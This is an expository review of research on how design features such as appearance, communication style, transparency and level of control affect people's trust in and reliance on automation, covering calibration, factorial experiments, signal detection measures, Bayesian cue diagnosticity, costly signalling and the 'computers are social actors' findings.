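# Design features that shape trust in automation independently of reliability

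## Trust, reliance and the design features that affect them

Automation is technology that selects data, processes information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. Examples include autopilots, adaptive cruise control and AI systems that give advice. Users must judge how far to trust these systems, and engineers have studied that judgement since the 1970s. Trust depends heavily on how often a system is right, but also on how it looks, how easy it is to use, how it communicates, what information it gives about itself and how much control it leaves the user. These design features can raise or lower trust even when accuracy stays the same.

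*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system and saw either none of its reasoning, a brief version or an extensive version. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time without the reasoning and 90.7% with the extensive version. In a second phase, participants had a relevant piece of information, "Personality Fit", and were told that the AI lacked it, which gave them good reason to overrule it at times. Agreement fell to 77.3% without reasoning, but was 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning, so the length of the reasoning hardly mattered. These differences are small, at two to four percentage points, but only the display varied between conditions.

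*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) isolates the interface more strictly. A system drew boxes on images, and some participants could delete a box or draw a new one. The experimenters led them to believe, falsely, that the system was learning from these corrections. All participants saw the same outputs whatever they did. In earlier studies, people may have preferred the system they could correct because their corrections had improved it, and this design rules out that explanation. The chance to give feedback still changed how accurate people thought the system was and how much they trusted it, though the subjectivity of the task also mattered.

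### Trust and reliance

Most researchers in the field take their definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of work on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that a system will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behavior that follows, when the user accepts the system's output or leaves the task to it.

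Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because people who trust a system don't always rely on it. Following the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they argue that beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also affects reliance, since people who are sure of their own skill and doubt the machine tend to prefer manual control. In one comparison that Lee and See cite, students were more self-confident than pilots, tended to distrust the automation, and gave it less of the work.

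What people say about a system can differ from what they do with it, so it is worth checking which one an experiment measured. The experiment on AI reasoning measured reliance, by counting how often participants agreed with the AI, although the paper's title uses the word "trust".

Reliability, by contrast, is a property of the machine, the share of cases in which its output is correct or it works as intended. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, complains that authors often confuse a system's trustworthiness, which can be measured objectively, with a particular person's trust in it. Separating the two makes it possible to define overtrust as trust higher than the system's reliability warrants, and undertrust as trust lower than it warrants. As an example of overtrust, Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step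 in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of undertrust is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is one of three concepts Lee and See use to describe how well trust fits a system's capabilities. A well-calibrated user trusts a system about as much as its capabilities warrant.

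Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose a technician works with three alarms that are right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, but expects them to be right 78%, 80% and 82% of the time. The technician's trust has low resolution because it varies by only 4 percentage points while the alarms' accuracy varies by 35. As a result, the technician overtrusts the worst alarm and undertrusts the best one, even though the average expectation (80%) is close to the average accuracy (78%).

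Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Functional specificity means that trust differs between a system's functions and modes. In simulated plants, for example, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability as they happen, including changes caused by the surroundings.

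In *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real railway signalling system, signallers gave a neutral answer when asked about their overall trust in the automation. But they all agreed that it performs well in normal running, and strongly disagreed that it works well during disruption. They may have learned which situations to trust it in, and take over by hand in the rest. Trust like this has good specificity, but it means the automation helps least when the workload is heaviest.

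At its most specific, trust applies to single outputs, so that a person accepts one answer and rejects another. Researchers call this ability discrimination and can measure it separately from a person's general readiness to accept whatever the system produces.

### Where design enters

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also called *Trust in automation*, gathered experiments from January 2002 to June 2013. They included a paper only if it reported an experiment in which people interacted with an automated system to achieve a goal, and the experimenters measured how trust or trust-related behaviour varied with another factor. The resulting 101 papers contained 127 studies, which they sorted into three layers of trust.

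Dispositional trust is a person's tendency to trust automation in general. It varies with culture, age, gender and personality, and it changes little over time.

Situational trust depends on external circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task or the complexity of the system, and on factors internal to the user, such as mood and self-confidence.

Learned trust comes from what a person knows about a system or others like it. Hoff and Bashir divide it into initial learned trust, which people form before using the system, based on its reputation or their experience with similar ones, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use.

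Design features belong mainly to dynamic learned trust. Borg (2024), in *Trust Calibration in IDEs*, describes this part of the model as a loop. How much the user relies on the system affects how well the work goes. The user sees the results and adjusts their trust, which affects how much they rely on the system next time. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, illustrate such a loop with 15 drivers who used adaptive cruise control for the first time and drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth.

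Users rarely observe automation directly. Lee and See point out that direct observation is often impractical or impossible, so people learn what a system is doing through a display. Design features therefore affect how users perceive the system's performance, and two systems with identical records can leave different impressions.

Walker and colleagues object that the model does not clearly separate situational from learned trust, and that researchers have confused the literature by using the terms interchangeably. Appearance is also hard to assign to a single layer. People see a system before they see any of its results, so its looks presumably shape both their initial expectations and what they learn later.

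Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, note that nearly 80% of the studies in the review came from just four categories of domain, with military and security uses prominent among them. The review was also completed years before people commonly used chatbots for advice. Its categories apply readily to AI advice, but the size of any effect may differ.

### The five features

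Hoff and Bashir name five design features: appearance, ease of use, communication style, transparency and feedback, and level of control.

Appearance is a system's visual form, from the layout of a screen to a face or a body. *The role of trust in teaming humans and machines* (2022), a page by the defence company QinetiQ, uses the same list and also counts a system's name and gender as part of appearance.

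Ease of use is how little effort it takes to operate the system and make sense of what it shows.

Communication style is how a system addresses its user. For example, a system can give the same information in speech or text, in a human or synthetic voice, or in polite or curt wording.

Transparency is the display of a system's purpose, reasoning, limits or expected results. Hoff and Bashir group it with feedback, but it helps to keep outcome feedback separate. Outcome feedback shows users after the event whether an output was correct, which gives them direct evidence of reliability that an explanation of the system's reasoning does not necessarily provide.

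Level of control is how much of the task the automation does by itself and how far the user can adjust, correct or overrule it.

Hurst and Sintov (2022), in *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, summarize earlier research as showing that people are more likely to trust automation that looks human-like, communicates politely and is easy to use. According to *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, numerous studies have found that knowing a system's inner workings raises trust. The same paper reports that people trust a system more when they can adjust it, but describes the relationship between trust and the amount of control given to the automation as ambiguous.

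How much these design features matter depends on what the automation does. Sheridan compares the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor with an espresso machine. The shutdown has to work instantly and without an operator, so reliability is critical and nearly everything that makes interaction pleasant is irrelevant. But an owner may return a perfectly working espresso machine because it looks gaudy.

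### More trust or better judgement

These findings all concern the amount of trust. They leave open the central question about each of the five features, which is whether it helps people accept correct output and reject wrong output or only makes them more willing to accept everything.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), an experiment on explanations from large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), used a payment scheme that illustrates the difference. Each participant judged eight answers from an AI system, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement. A participant who believed every answer would earn one dollar of a possible two, as would one who believed none. To earn more, a participant had to tell right answers from wrong ones, and an explanation that only made the AI more convincing would not help with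 that.

Outside the laboratory, making users more willing to accept output in general can still be worthwhile. Suppose a feature makes people accept ten more outputs in every hundred, regardless of whether those outputs are right. If the system is right 95% of the time, nine or ten of the extra acceptances will be correct, and a user who had been ignoring good advice will be better off. But when Borg and colleagues had language models clean up poorly structured JavaScript code, the raw output was correct in only 37% of cases. With a tool like that, about six of the ten extra acceptances would be mistakes.

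The feedback loop makes both problems worse. People seldom use a system they distrust, so they see little of what it can do and their trust has no chance to grow. A friendlier interface might get them to try it, and they could then come to trust it based on its performance. Overtrust can also persist. Lee and See note that operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. A more appealing interface then reduces the checking that would have exposed the problem.

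Even so, some people treat more trust as the goal. QinetiQ presents the five features as ways to reach "a greater degree of trust", and Walker and colleagues complain that some researchers still aim for maximum trust regardless of the technology. Lee and See advised, "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." This is difficult because the same interface usually reaches people who trust the system too little and people who trust it too much. A feature that only makes everyone more willing to accept the system's output will help the first group but harm the second, whereas one that helps people tell correct output from incorrect output can help both.

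## How experiments separate design from reliability and measure calibration

An experiment can show whether a feature improves people's judgement only if the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong and keeps the outputs the same while changing the interface. Many studies don't do this. Miller (2022) complains in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* that most studies ask people to rate their trust in a model after an explanation and count any rise as a success. The researchers usually can't tell whether the model deserved that trust, and if the model was poor, the ratings should have fallen.

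### The factorial design

Experimenters usually separate the effects of a design feature from those of the system's reliability with a factorial design, in which they vary the two independently and test every combination.

The experimenter first prepares a set of cases with known answers and decides which ones the system will get wrong. With 40 cases, a high-reliability version might get 32 right (80%) and a low-reliability version 24 (60%). The number, type and timing of the errors have to match across interfaces. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 studies, cites one experiment in which false alarms damaged trust more than missed events did, and another in which the most recent events affected trust the most. An interface with more false alarms, or with a run of errors just before the questionnaire,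 would therefore get lower trust ratings even if its design were no worse.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) show in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI) how much the choice of cases can affect a study's results. They asked 418 people in the UK to assess an AI system's predictions about skin lesions. They varied the briefing people received about the system and showed each person one of five fixed packages of 15 cases. Every package contained at least one correct and one incorrect prediction of each kind, cancerous and benign. The package explained substantially more of the variation in the results than the briefing did. If one briefing group had received more of the difficult packages, the difference could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the briefing.

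Next, the experimenter makes two versions of the interface that differ in one feature and randomly assigns people to the four combinations of interface and reliability. Some experimenters instead have each person use all four, which cancels out differences in how trusting people are, but participants may notice what is changing. Experiments on the etiquette of a diagnostic aid and the look of a car's infotainment screen have used versions of this approach.

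A manipulation check then tests whether people noticed the feature. Without one, a null result might only mean that nobody saw it. Ventura and colleagues warned one group that small distortions, such as blurring, could change the AI's prediction. That group scored 3.99 on the check, and the others scored 3.40. The check passed, although answers to its two questions were poorly consistent with each other.

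Finally, the experimenter measures trust ratings and reliance, preferably when users have something to lose, since trust only matters then. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found that about 46% of the user studies it examined used points to simulate risk, and about 22% paid bonuses for performance.

Suppose people rate their trust from 0 to 100. With a plain interface, they give a system that is 60% reliable a rating of 50 and one that is 80% reliable a rating of 70. If a polished interface raises these ratings to 60 and 80, design has a main effect, because people trust the polished version ten points more at both levels of reliability. If the ratings become 45 and 85 instead, there is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the interface depends on reliability. Here the polished interface widens the gap between the two systems from 20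 points to 40. An interaction can also narrow the gap. If the polished interface produced ratings of 70 and 75, the gap would shrink to 5 points, and people's trust would reflect much less of the difference in reliability.

A wider gap isn't always an improvement, since people can overreact to a change in reliability. It also doesn't show that they can tell one system's right answers from its wrong ones, because a user might correctly rank two systems without knowing which individual answers to reject.

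### Where the separation fails

A design feature can make an aid more useful even when an experiment holds the aid's error rate constant. A written explanation may contain facts that help the reader solve the case, and a warning that arrives two seconds earlier gives a driver more time to brake. People may then rely on the aid more because it helps them more. This is a benefit of the design, but it isn't evidence that design affects trust independently of performance.

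A design feature can also change how reliable the system seems. Users may take a tidy screen as a sign of accurate software, or the interface may affect how many errors they notice. If a system makes eight mistakes, someone with a cluttered display might notice three of them, while someone with a clear display might notice seven.

Whether this is a confound depends on the claim. If the claim is only that design affects trust, a false impression of accuracy may be how it does so. Wischnewski and colleagues call the resulting trust unwarranted because a human-like appearance, for example, doesn't make a system more reliable. But if the claim is that a feature raises trust apart from any belief about accuracy, the experimenter has to ask people how accurate they think the system is and analyse those estimates separately. That may be hard, since participants in the skin-lesion study struggled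 to distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy.

The feature may also improve the user's own performance. People who ignore the aid and get 75% of two-option questions right by themselves will match its correct advice 75% of the time and its wrong advice 25% of the time, so they will seem to be judging the advice well. If a clearer layout then raises their own accuracy to 85%, the figures become 85% and 15%. The layout would seem to have taught them when to trust the aid, even though they still ignored the aid's advice.

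Many experimenters ask people to answer alone first, then show them the advice and let them change their answers. This separates people who followed the advice from people who already agreed with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. But committing to an answer first also makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, as Ventura and colleagues note from earlier work. The procedure therefore changes some of the behaviour it is supposed to measure, and people who see the advice straight away in everyday use may rely on it more.

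### Why trust ratings and reliance diverge

Experimenters often measure trust with a questionnaire. Wischnewski and colleagues found that the most common one, used in 16 studies, was a scale published by Jian and colleagues in 2000. It asks people how far they agree with twelve statements, some about confidence in the system and others about suspicion of it. Experimenters measure reliance by counting how often people follow the system's advice or how many tasks they hand over to it.

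Trust ratings and reliance can differ because trust scales often measure more than how accurate people expect a system to be. People may judge a system's competence, its workings and the intentions behind it separately. In one study that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, people saw systems that made ethical decisions as more capable but less moral. Similarly, a friendlier voice could improve people's opinion of a system's intentions without changing how often they expect it to be right, and so raise their trust ratings but not their reliance.

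People also rely on automation for reasons other than trust. Someone with a hundred images to check may hand them to an aid they distrust to save work, and at least one experiment found that people relied on automation more when their workload rose. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* describes an experiment in which trust ratings and reliance diverged.

Ratings are also hard to compare with reliability. For example, it is unclear whether a score of 5 out of 7 is too high for a system that is right 80% of the time. Behaviour can be easier to judge, because an experimenter can sometimes work out what an ideal user would do. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a task in which participants searched images for dangerous vehicles, either checking each image themselves or leaving it to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy,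 so the researchers could calculate the best number of images to hand over at a given reliability. Handing over 18 might then count as overtrust and 10 as undertrust.

Comparing ratings between studies is harder still. Razin and Feigh (2023) found in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* that many researchers had written their own questionnaires because there was no standard one, and that validation was inconsistent. Walker and colleagues concluded that measures of trust in driving automation often lack objectivity, reliability and validity.

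### Measuring discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Counting how often people follow advice avoids some of these problems but mixes good decisions with bad ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, separates the two. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people who receive advice from AI.

The method needs two numbers. H, the hit rate, is the share of correct outputs that the user accepts. F, the false alarm rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts.

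The theory assumes that every output leaves the user with an impression of how right it seems. Correct outputs seem more right on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, so the user picks a cut-off and accepts everything above it. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong outputs make, in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. If both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, then:

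d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.4) is about −0.25. A d′ of zero means the user accepts wrong outputs as often as correct ones. A negative c means the user tends to accept outputs, and a positive c means the user tends to reject them.

The formulas fail when H or F is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This happens often in short experiments. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a common correction, which adds one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of outputs. A person who accepts all four correct answers in a set then gets an H of 4.5/5, or 0.9, rather than 1. With so few answers, a single person's d′ is still very rough. In the same paper, a hit is a caught error, which leaves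 d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so comparing thresholds across studies requires checking how each study defines its terms.

### A worked example

In this invented example, users of a plain interface accept 70% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. Feature A raises these figures to 85% and 60%. Feature B also raises acceptance of correct outputs to 85% but lowers acceptance of wrong ones to 25%. The last two columns show how often users get the answer right on a two-option task, where rejecting the advice means choosing the other option.

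| Interface | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy when aid is right 80% of the time | Accuracy when aid is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | −0.14 | 68% | 65% |
| With feature A | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.64 | 76% | 62.5% |
| With feature B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.71 | −0.18 | 83% | 80% |

Feature A moves only the threshold and leaves d′ unchanged, so users accept more of the aid's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Feature B more than doubles d′ and barely moves the threshold. Yet A would look better in a study that measured only agreement. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, users agree with it in 64% of cases with the plain interface, 80% with feature A and 73% with feature B.

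The accuracy figures come from adding two kinds of success, accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. If R is the aid's reliability, then:

accuracy = R × H + (1 − R) × (1 − F)

When the aid is right 80% of the time, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 68%, with the plain interface and 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 76%, with feature A. When the aid is right half the time, feature A lowers accuracy from 65% to 62.5%.

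Feature A raises H by 0.15, which adds 0.15 × R to accuracy, and raises F by 0.20, which subtracts 0.20 × (1 − R). The gain equals the loss at the break-even point, where R is 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. Feature A increases users' accuracy if the aid is more reliable than that and reduces it if the aid is less reliable.

This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If accepting a wrong output did five times as much damage as rejecting a correct one, the break-even point would rise to about 87%, and feature A would do harm even with the 80% aid. On tasks with more than two options, the break-even point would be lower, because someone who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer.

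Even the improvement to 76% falls short of the 80% that a user would get by accepting every output of that aid. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If all mistakes are equally bad and d′ is 0.78, the best threshold for the 80% aid is about −1.8, where users accept nearly everything and are right just over 80% of the time. For the 50% aid, the best threshold is zero, which gives about 65%. Users of the plain interface are therefore close to ideal for the poor aid and much too cautious for the good one. Only feature B lets users do clearly better than the good aid alone.

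Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that lower trust makes overtrust less likely but also reduces reliance overall. In signal detection terms, making users more suspicious shifts their criterion (c) without changing their sensitivity (d′).

Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. When people's own answers differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4, which means that people were poor at telling correct AI answers from wrong ones, and a c of about 0.6, which means that they leaned heavily towards their own answers. These values can't be compared directly with those in the invented example, which includes cases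 where the user agreed with the aid from the start.

The way to improve results differed by task. On the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%, so accepting more advice would have improved people's results. On a task of classifying book reviews as positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and the threshold was already close to neutral. To improve much, people would have needed to recognise more reliably when the AI was right.

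### How often studies measure calibration

Wischnewski and colleagues kept only 96 of the more than 1,000 papers their search returned. To qualify, a study had to measure trust, specify what the system could do and compare the two. A study that only compared trust with and without an explanation did not count. The search also returned duplicates, theory papers and work on other subjects, so these numbers don't show what share of trust experiments measure calibration. The survey excluded various health studies because they tried to raise trust regardless of the system's abilities, and only two medical papers remained.

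Most of those 96 studies tested whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. This is a fairly weak test, because people can pass it while overtrusting both systems. Only 18 papers included a behavioural measure of how far users departed from ideal reliance.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* covers 65 papers on appropriate trust from 2012 to mid-2022. About 40% measured trust through self-reports, 26% through behaviour and 20% through both, while the rest had no user study that measured it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions.

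Later studies of AI advice pay more attention to whether the advice was right, at least among the 22 that Raees and Papangelis selected for this purpose from 729 search results. Ten measured how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and nine measured how often people who were right at first resisted wrong advice. The first rate is H and the second is 1 − F, for cases where the person initially disagreed with the advice, so readers can calculate d′ and c from any study that reports both.

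The most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies, was still the accuracy of the final decision, which feature A would improve whenever the aid was good enough. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and eight reported under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), so at least five reported over-reliance without under-reliance. A feature that only made people more suspicious would reduce over-reliance, so it would look like a success unless the study also measured under-reliance.

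## How people infer competence from surface cues

Users have to infer how reliable a system is from what they can see, such as some of its outputs, its screen, its wording and whatever its developer chose to disclose.

### Analytic, analogical and affective routes

Lee and See describe three routes by which people turn such information into trust.

When people judge automation analytically, they reason from evidence. For example, a plant operator who knows how often a controller fails and how serious each failure is can work out whether to leave it on.

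On the analogical route, people judge a system by its category, its reputation or a rule of thumb. False alarms tend to make people slower to respond to later warnings, but in a study Lee and See cite, a rumour understating how often false alarms occurred counteracted this slowdown.

On the affective route, people judge by feeling. Lee and See quote a boiler operator who used to judge the fire by its colour and sound, and felt uncomfortable after computers removed those cues. The unease came from losing familiar cues, and the operator mentions no fault in the new equipment in the quotation.

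Lee and See think that analysis better describes how much people ought to trust a system than how trust develops. A full analysis requires a working knowledge of the system, which few users of complex automation have, and time and attention that they may need for other tasks. Category judgements and feelings require much less, and feelings can also be a good guide. In a gambling experiment that Lee and See describe, healthy participants began to avoid the risky choices before they consciously recognised the risk. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who lacked the usual emotional response to losses, did much worse. However, gambling tasks give quick and accurate feedback, and a user who never learns which outputs were wrong can't train their feelings in this way.

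Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, draw a similar distinction from research on how people judge websites. In systematic processing, people examine the content closely. In heuristic processing, they apply a rule of thumb to a cue, such as "an authority approved it, so it's sound" or "it can explain itself, so it must be capable". People rely on these rules when they lack the ability or motivation to examine the content. Liao and Sundar don't treat every rule of thumb as a mistake, and the same cue can help an expert but mislead a novice. Someone who knows a subject well may be right to take an AI system's agreement with their view as a sign of its ability, but when a beginner does the same, the system may simply share the beginner's errors.

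### From a system's qualities to a user's judgement

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) present a trustworthiness assessment model based on psychologists' accounts of how people judge each other's personalities. Nobody can observe extraversion directly, but people infer it from cues such as a colourful wardrobe and a lot of talking. Nobody can directly observe a system's actual trustworthiness either, so users rely on cues such as test results, error messages and outputs. They notice some of these, give each a weight and arrive at a perceived trustworthiness.

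Actual trustworthiness in this model depends partly on the user. A diagnostic aid that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, but not for an expert who would do better. A system can also work better for some people than for others, for example if it recognises melanoma in 95% of cases on light skin but 80% on dark skin. Two users may therefore disagree about whether a system is trustworthy and both be correct.

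The inference can go wrong at any step, even if the others go well.

The quality of a system's training data is a useful cue to how well the system will work, but users often have no access to that information.

People may not notice a cue even when it is present. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of information about training data behind a barely visible link. Time pressure, mood and divided attention also affect what people notice.

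Users may notice an irrelevant cue, such as a human-like appearance, which a developer can give to any system. Lee and See mention research in which a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy and an informal one made it seem less so. In *CASA renovations*, Ratan, Jang and colleagues (2025) found that social cues in an app for renting e-scooters improved people's attitudes to the scooter itself, although the app and the scooter are separate technologies.

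Finally, users may give a relevant cue the wrong weight. Lay people's views of a system seem to depend more on a few experiences of their own than on large-scale test results, and early errors count for more than later ones. Someone who sees an aid fail twice in its first five cases may dismiss it even if it was right in 95% of ten thousand tests.

Many cues, such as certificates, reviews and a colleague's recommendation, come from other people. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues. They save users the work of testing a system themselves, but they also pass on other people's mistakes and priorities. A manager who recommends a system because it cuts costs may lead an employee to think it is accurate.

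The model is a theory meant to organise research rather than a tested result. It is still useful for diagnosing a bad design, because each failure needs a different remedy. For example, publishing more test results won't help users who overlook the ones already on the screen.

Liao and Sundar's MATCH model starts from the cues a designer can show users. These cues come from the AI's output, information about how it works, and the means of interacting with it, including its visual design. Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the developer uses it truthfully, it reflects a real quality of the system, and users who see it end up with trust that matches that quality. A cue can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. For example, an accurate explanation of a system's reasoning can still produce overtrust if people are impressed that there is an explanation and don't read it. To test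 the third condition, Liao and Sundar propose changing the underlying quality and checking whether trust changes with it, much as a factorial experiment does with reliability.

### What a polished interface is worth as evidence

A polished interface is evidence that a product is reliable if polish is more common among reliable products than unreliable ones. Suppose 50 of 100 products are reliable, and polish appears in 80% of the reliable products and 40% of the unreliable ones. Then 40 polished products are reliable and 20 are not, so a buyer who sees polish should raise the estimated chance of reliability from 0.5 to 40/60, or about 0.67. Only 10 of the 40 unpolished products are reliable, so a lack of polish should lower the estimate to 0.25.

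Now suppose that good templates become available and 90% of both reliable and unreliable products are polished. Of the polished products, 45 are reliable and 45 aren't, so learning that a product is polished leaves the chance that it is reliable at 0.5. Polish is no longer evidence of reliability, even though more of the reliable products are polished than before.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result:

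odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of reliable products with the cue ÷ share of unreliable products with the cue)

In the first market the ratio is 0.8/0.4, or 2, so even odds become two to one. In the second it is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the odds don't change. A cue is diagnostic only if this ratio differs from 1, however common or impressive the cue is.

Buyers may not notice that the market has changed. If they keep using the old rule, they will give the 90 polished products a probability of 0.67 and the 10 plain ones 0.25. Their average estimate will be about 0.63 when the true figure is 0.5, and they will favour polished products for no good reason. Buyers can make this mistake while reasoning rationally, though it looks like the halo effect, in which one attractive quality influences people's judgement of the others.

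In a factorial experiment, the experimenter gives the polished interface to the reliable and unreliable versions equally often, so the ratio is 1 by design. Participants who trust the polished version more are mistaken in that experiment, but they may be following a rule that works in ordinary life, if developers who take care over the interface also tend to take care over the rest.

Even when more polished products tend to be more reliable, polish is evidence about the product as a whole, not about any single answer. A polished medical aid's interface looks the same whether the aid is right or wrong. Polish can justify a lower threshold for accepting answers from the better of two aids, but to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, users need cues that vary from one answer to the next.

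### Cheap and costly signals

Polish stopped being useful evidence of reliability in the example because developers of good and bad products could both afford it. Suppose a professional interface costs $5,000 and looking reliable brings in an extra $50,000 of sales. Both kinds of developer will pay for the interface, and the ratio will move towards 1.

Liao and Sundar apply costly signalling theory to this problem. Evolutionary psychologists use the theory to explain why animals and people can often believe each other's signals despite the temptation to deceive. A signal stays honest if sending it takes more effort or resources than a sender with less of the advertised quality could spare. They therefore recommend that the AI industry favour "expensive" cues, such as thorough documentation, records of independent audits and certification by an established review board.

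One application of signalling theory to trust cues defines expense as any investment that a developer must make to present a cue believably. This omits the theory's point that a signal stays informative because it costs more to send when the product is bad. An easy-to-use visual explanation is ranked as more expensive than an accuracy figure, but the explanation may cost about as much to build for a poor model as for a good one. If so, it favours developers with money, whether or not their models are good. An accuracy figure is cheap to display, but a false one becomes risky if outsiders can rerun the test.

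An independent audit on unseen cases fits the theory better. Suppose the audit costs $20,000 for a product that already works, but the developer of a bad product would have to spend $200,000 on repairs before it could pass. If certification would bring in $50,000 of sales, only the first developer has a reason to apply. If 60% of reliable products and 6% of unreliable ones are certified, a reliable product is 10 times as likely to have a certificate, and seeing one raises the probability that a product is reliable from 0.5 to 0.91. A missing certificate lowers that probability only to about 0.3, because many reliable products don't have one either.

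Liao and Sundar acknowledge that expensive cues could squeeze out small companies, which may have good products but no money for audits. Cues can also be faked. Schlicker and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the deliberately deceptive cues were false data about performance itself. A certificate or a display of a piece of content's origin is reliable evidence only while forging it costs more than it earns.

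### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed that people respond to computers with the social habits they use for each other, an account known as "computers are social actors", or CASA. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, explains their reasoning that people evolved fast, automatic reactions to social behaviour because only living things behaved socially for nearly all of human history. A computer that praises someone's work sets off the same reactions. People need not believe that the machine has human qualities, which is why Reeves and Nass distinguished their account from anthropomorphism.

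Nass and colleagues published the best-known test in 1994. A computer taught students some facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Ten students rated the computer's performance on that same machine, ten on an identical machine in another room and ten on paper. People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks, and the students treated the computer the same way, giving it an average of 5.6 out of 10 on the same machine and 4.5 on the one in the other room. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I". According to *Mobile Health Interventions*, a review of relationships between patients and health apps, the participants later denied having been polite to it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) lists related findings, including that people favoured computers presented as members of their own team.

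If this effect is real, some of the trust people report when they fill in a questionnaire on the system they are rating may be courtesy. The effect is weaker evidence that social cues make a machine seem competent, because the researchers combined 21 adjectives, including "competent", "friendly" and "fun", into a single score. A higher score therefore doesn't show that students thought better of the computer's ability.

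Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 participants, following the original scripts, and found no effect. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. Heyselaar's explanation is that a computer commenting on its own work was a novelty in the early 1990s but no longer was by 2022. Reeves and Nass had said that experience made no difference, so the result counts against an important part of their account. Participants might instead have assumed that the two machines were connected through the cloud, and been polite on both. The original study, with ten people in each group, may also have overestimated the effect or found one by chance.

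The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* offers some support for Heyselaar's explanation. It reports no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but a continuing effect in older adults, especially those aged 43 to 51. Its explanation for the difference is young people's familiarity with social cues from computers. Yet many people in their forties have also used computers for decades, so the effect may depend on the technology people grew up with rather than how much practice they have had.

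Researchers disagree about how much of the account holds today. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, regard its core assumption as still valid, with possible exceptions such as desktop computers. They note that a machine's use of language is a key trigger, which would make chatbots more likely to produce the effect than the plain text screens of 1994. They also cite the idea that people project human qualities onto a machine to make its behaviour seem more predictable. If so, people should do this most with complex systems, which are the hardest to analyse. *The User-In-Context Framework* raises the difficulty that the original experiments typically involved one session with a computer that followed fixed rules, while current chatbots remember their users and adapt to them.

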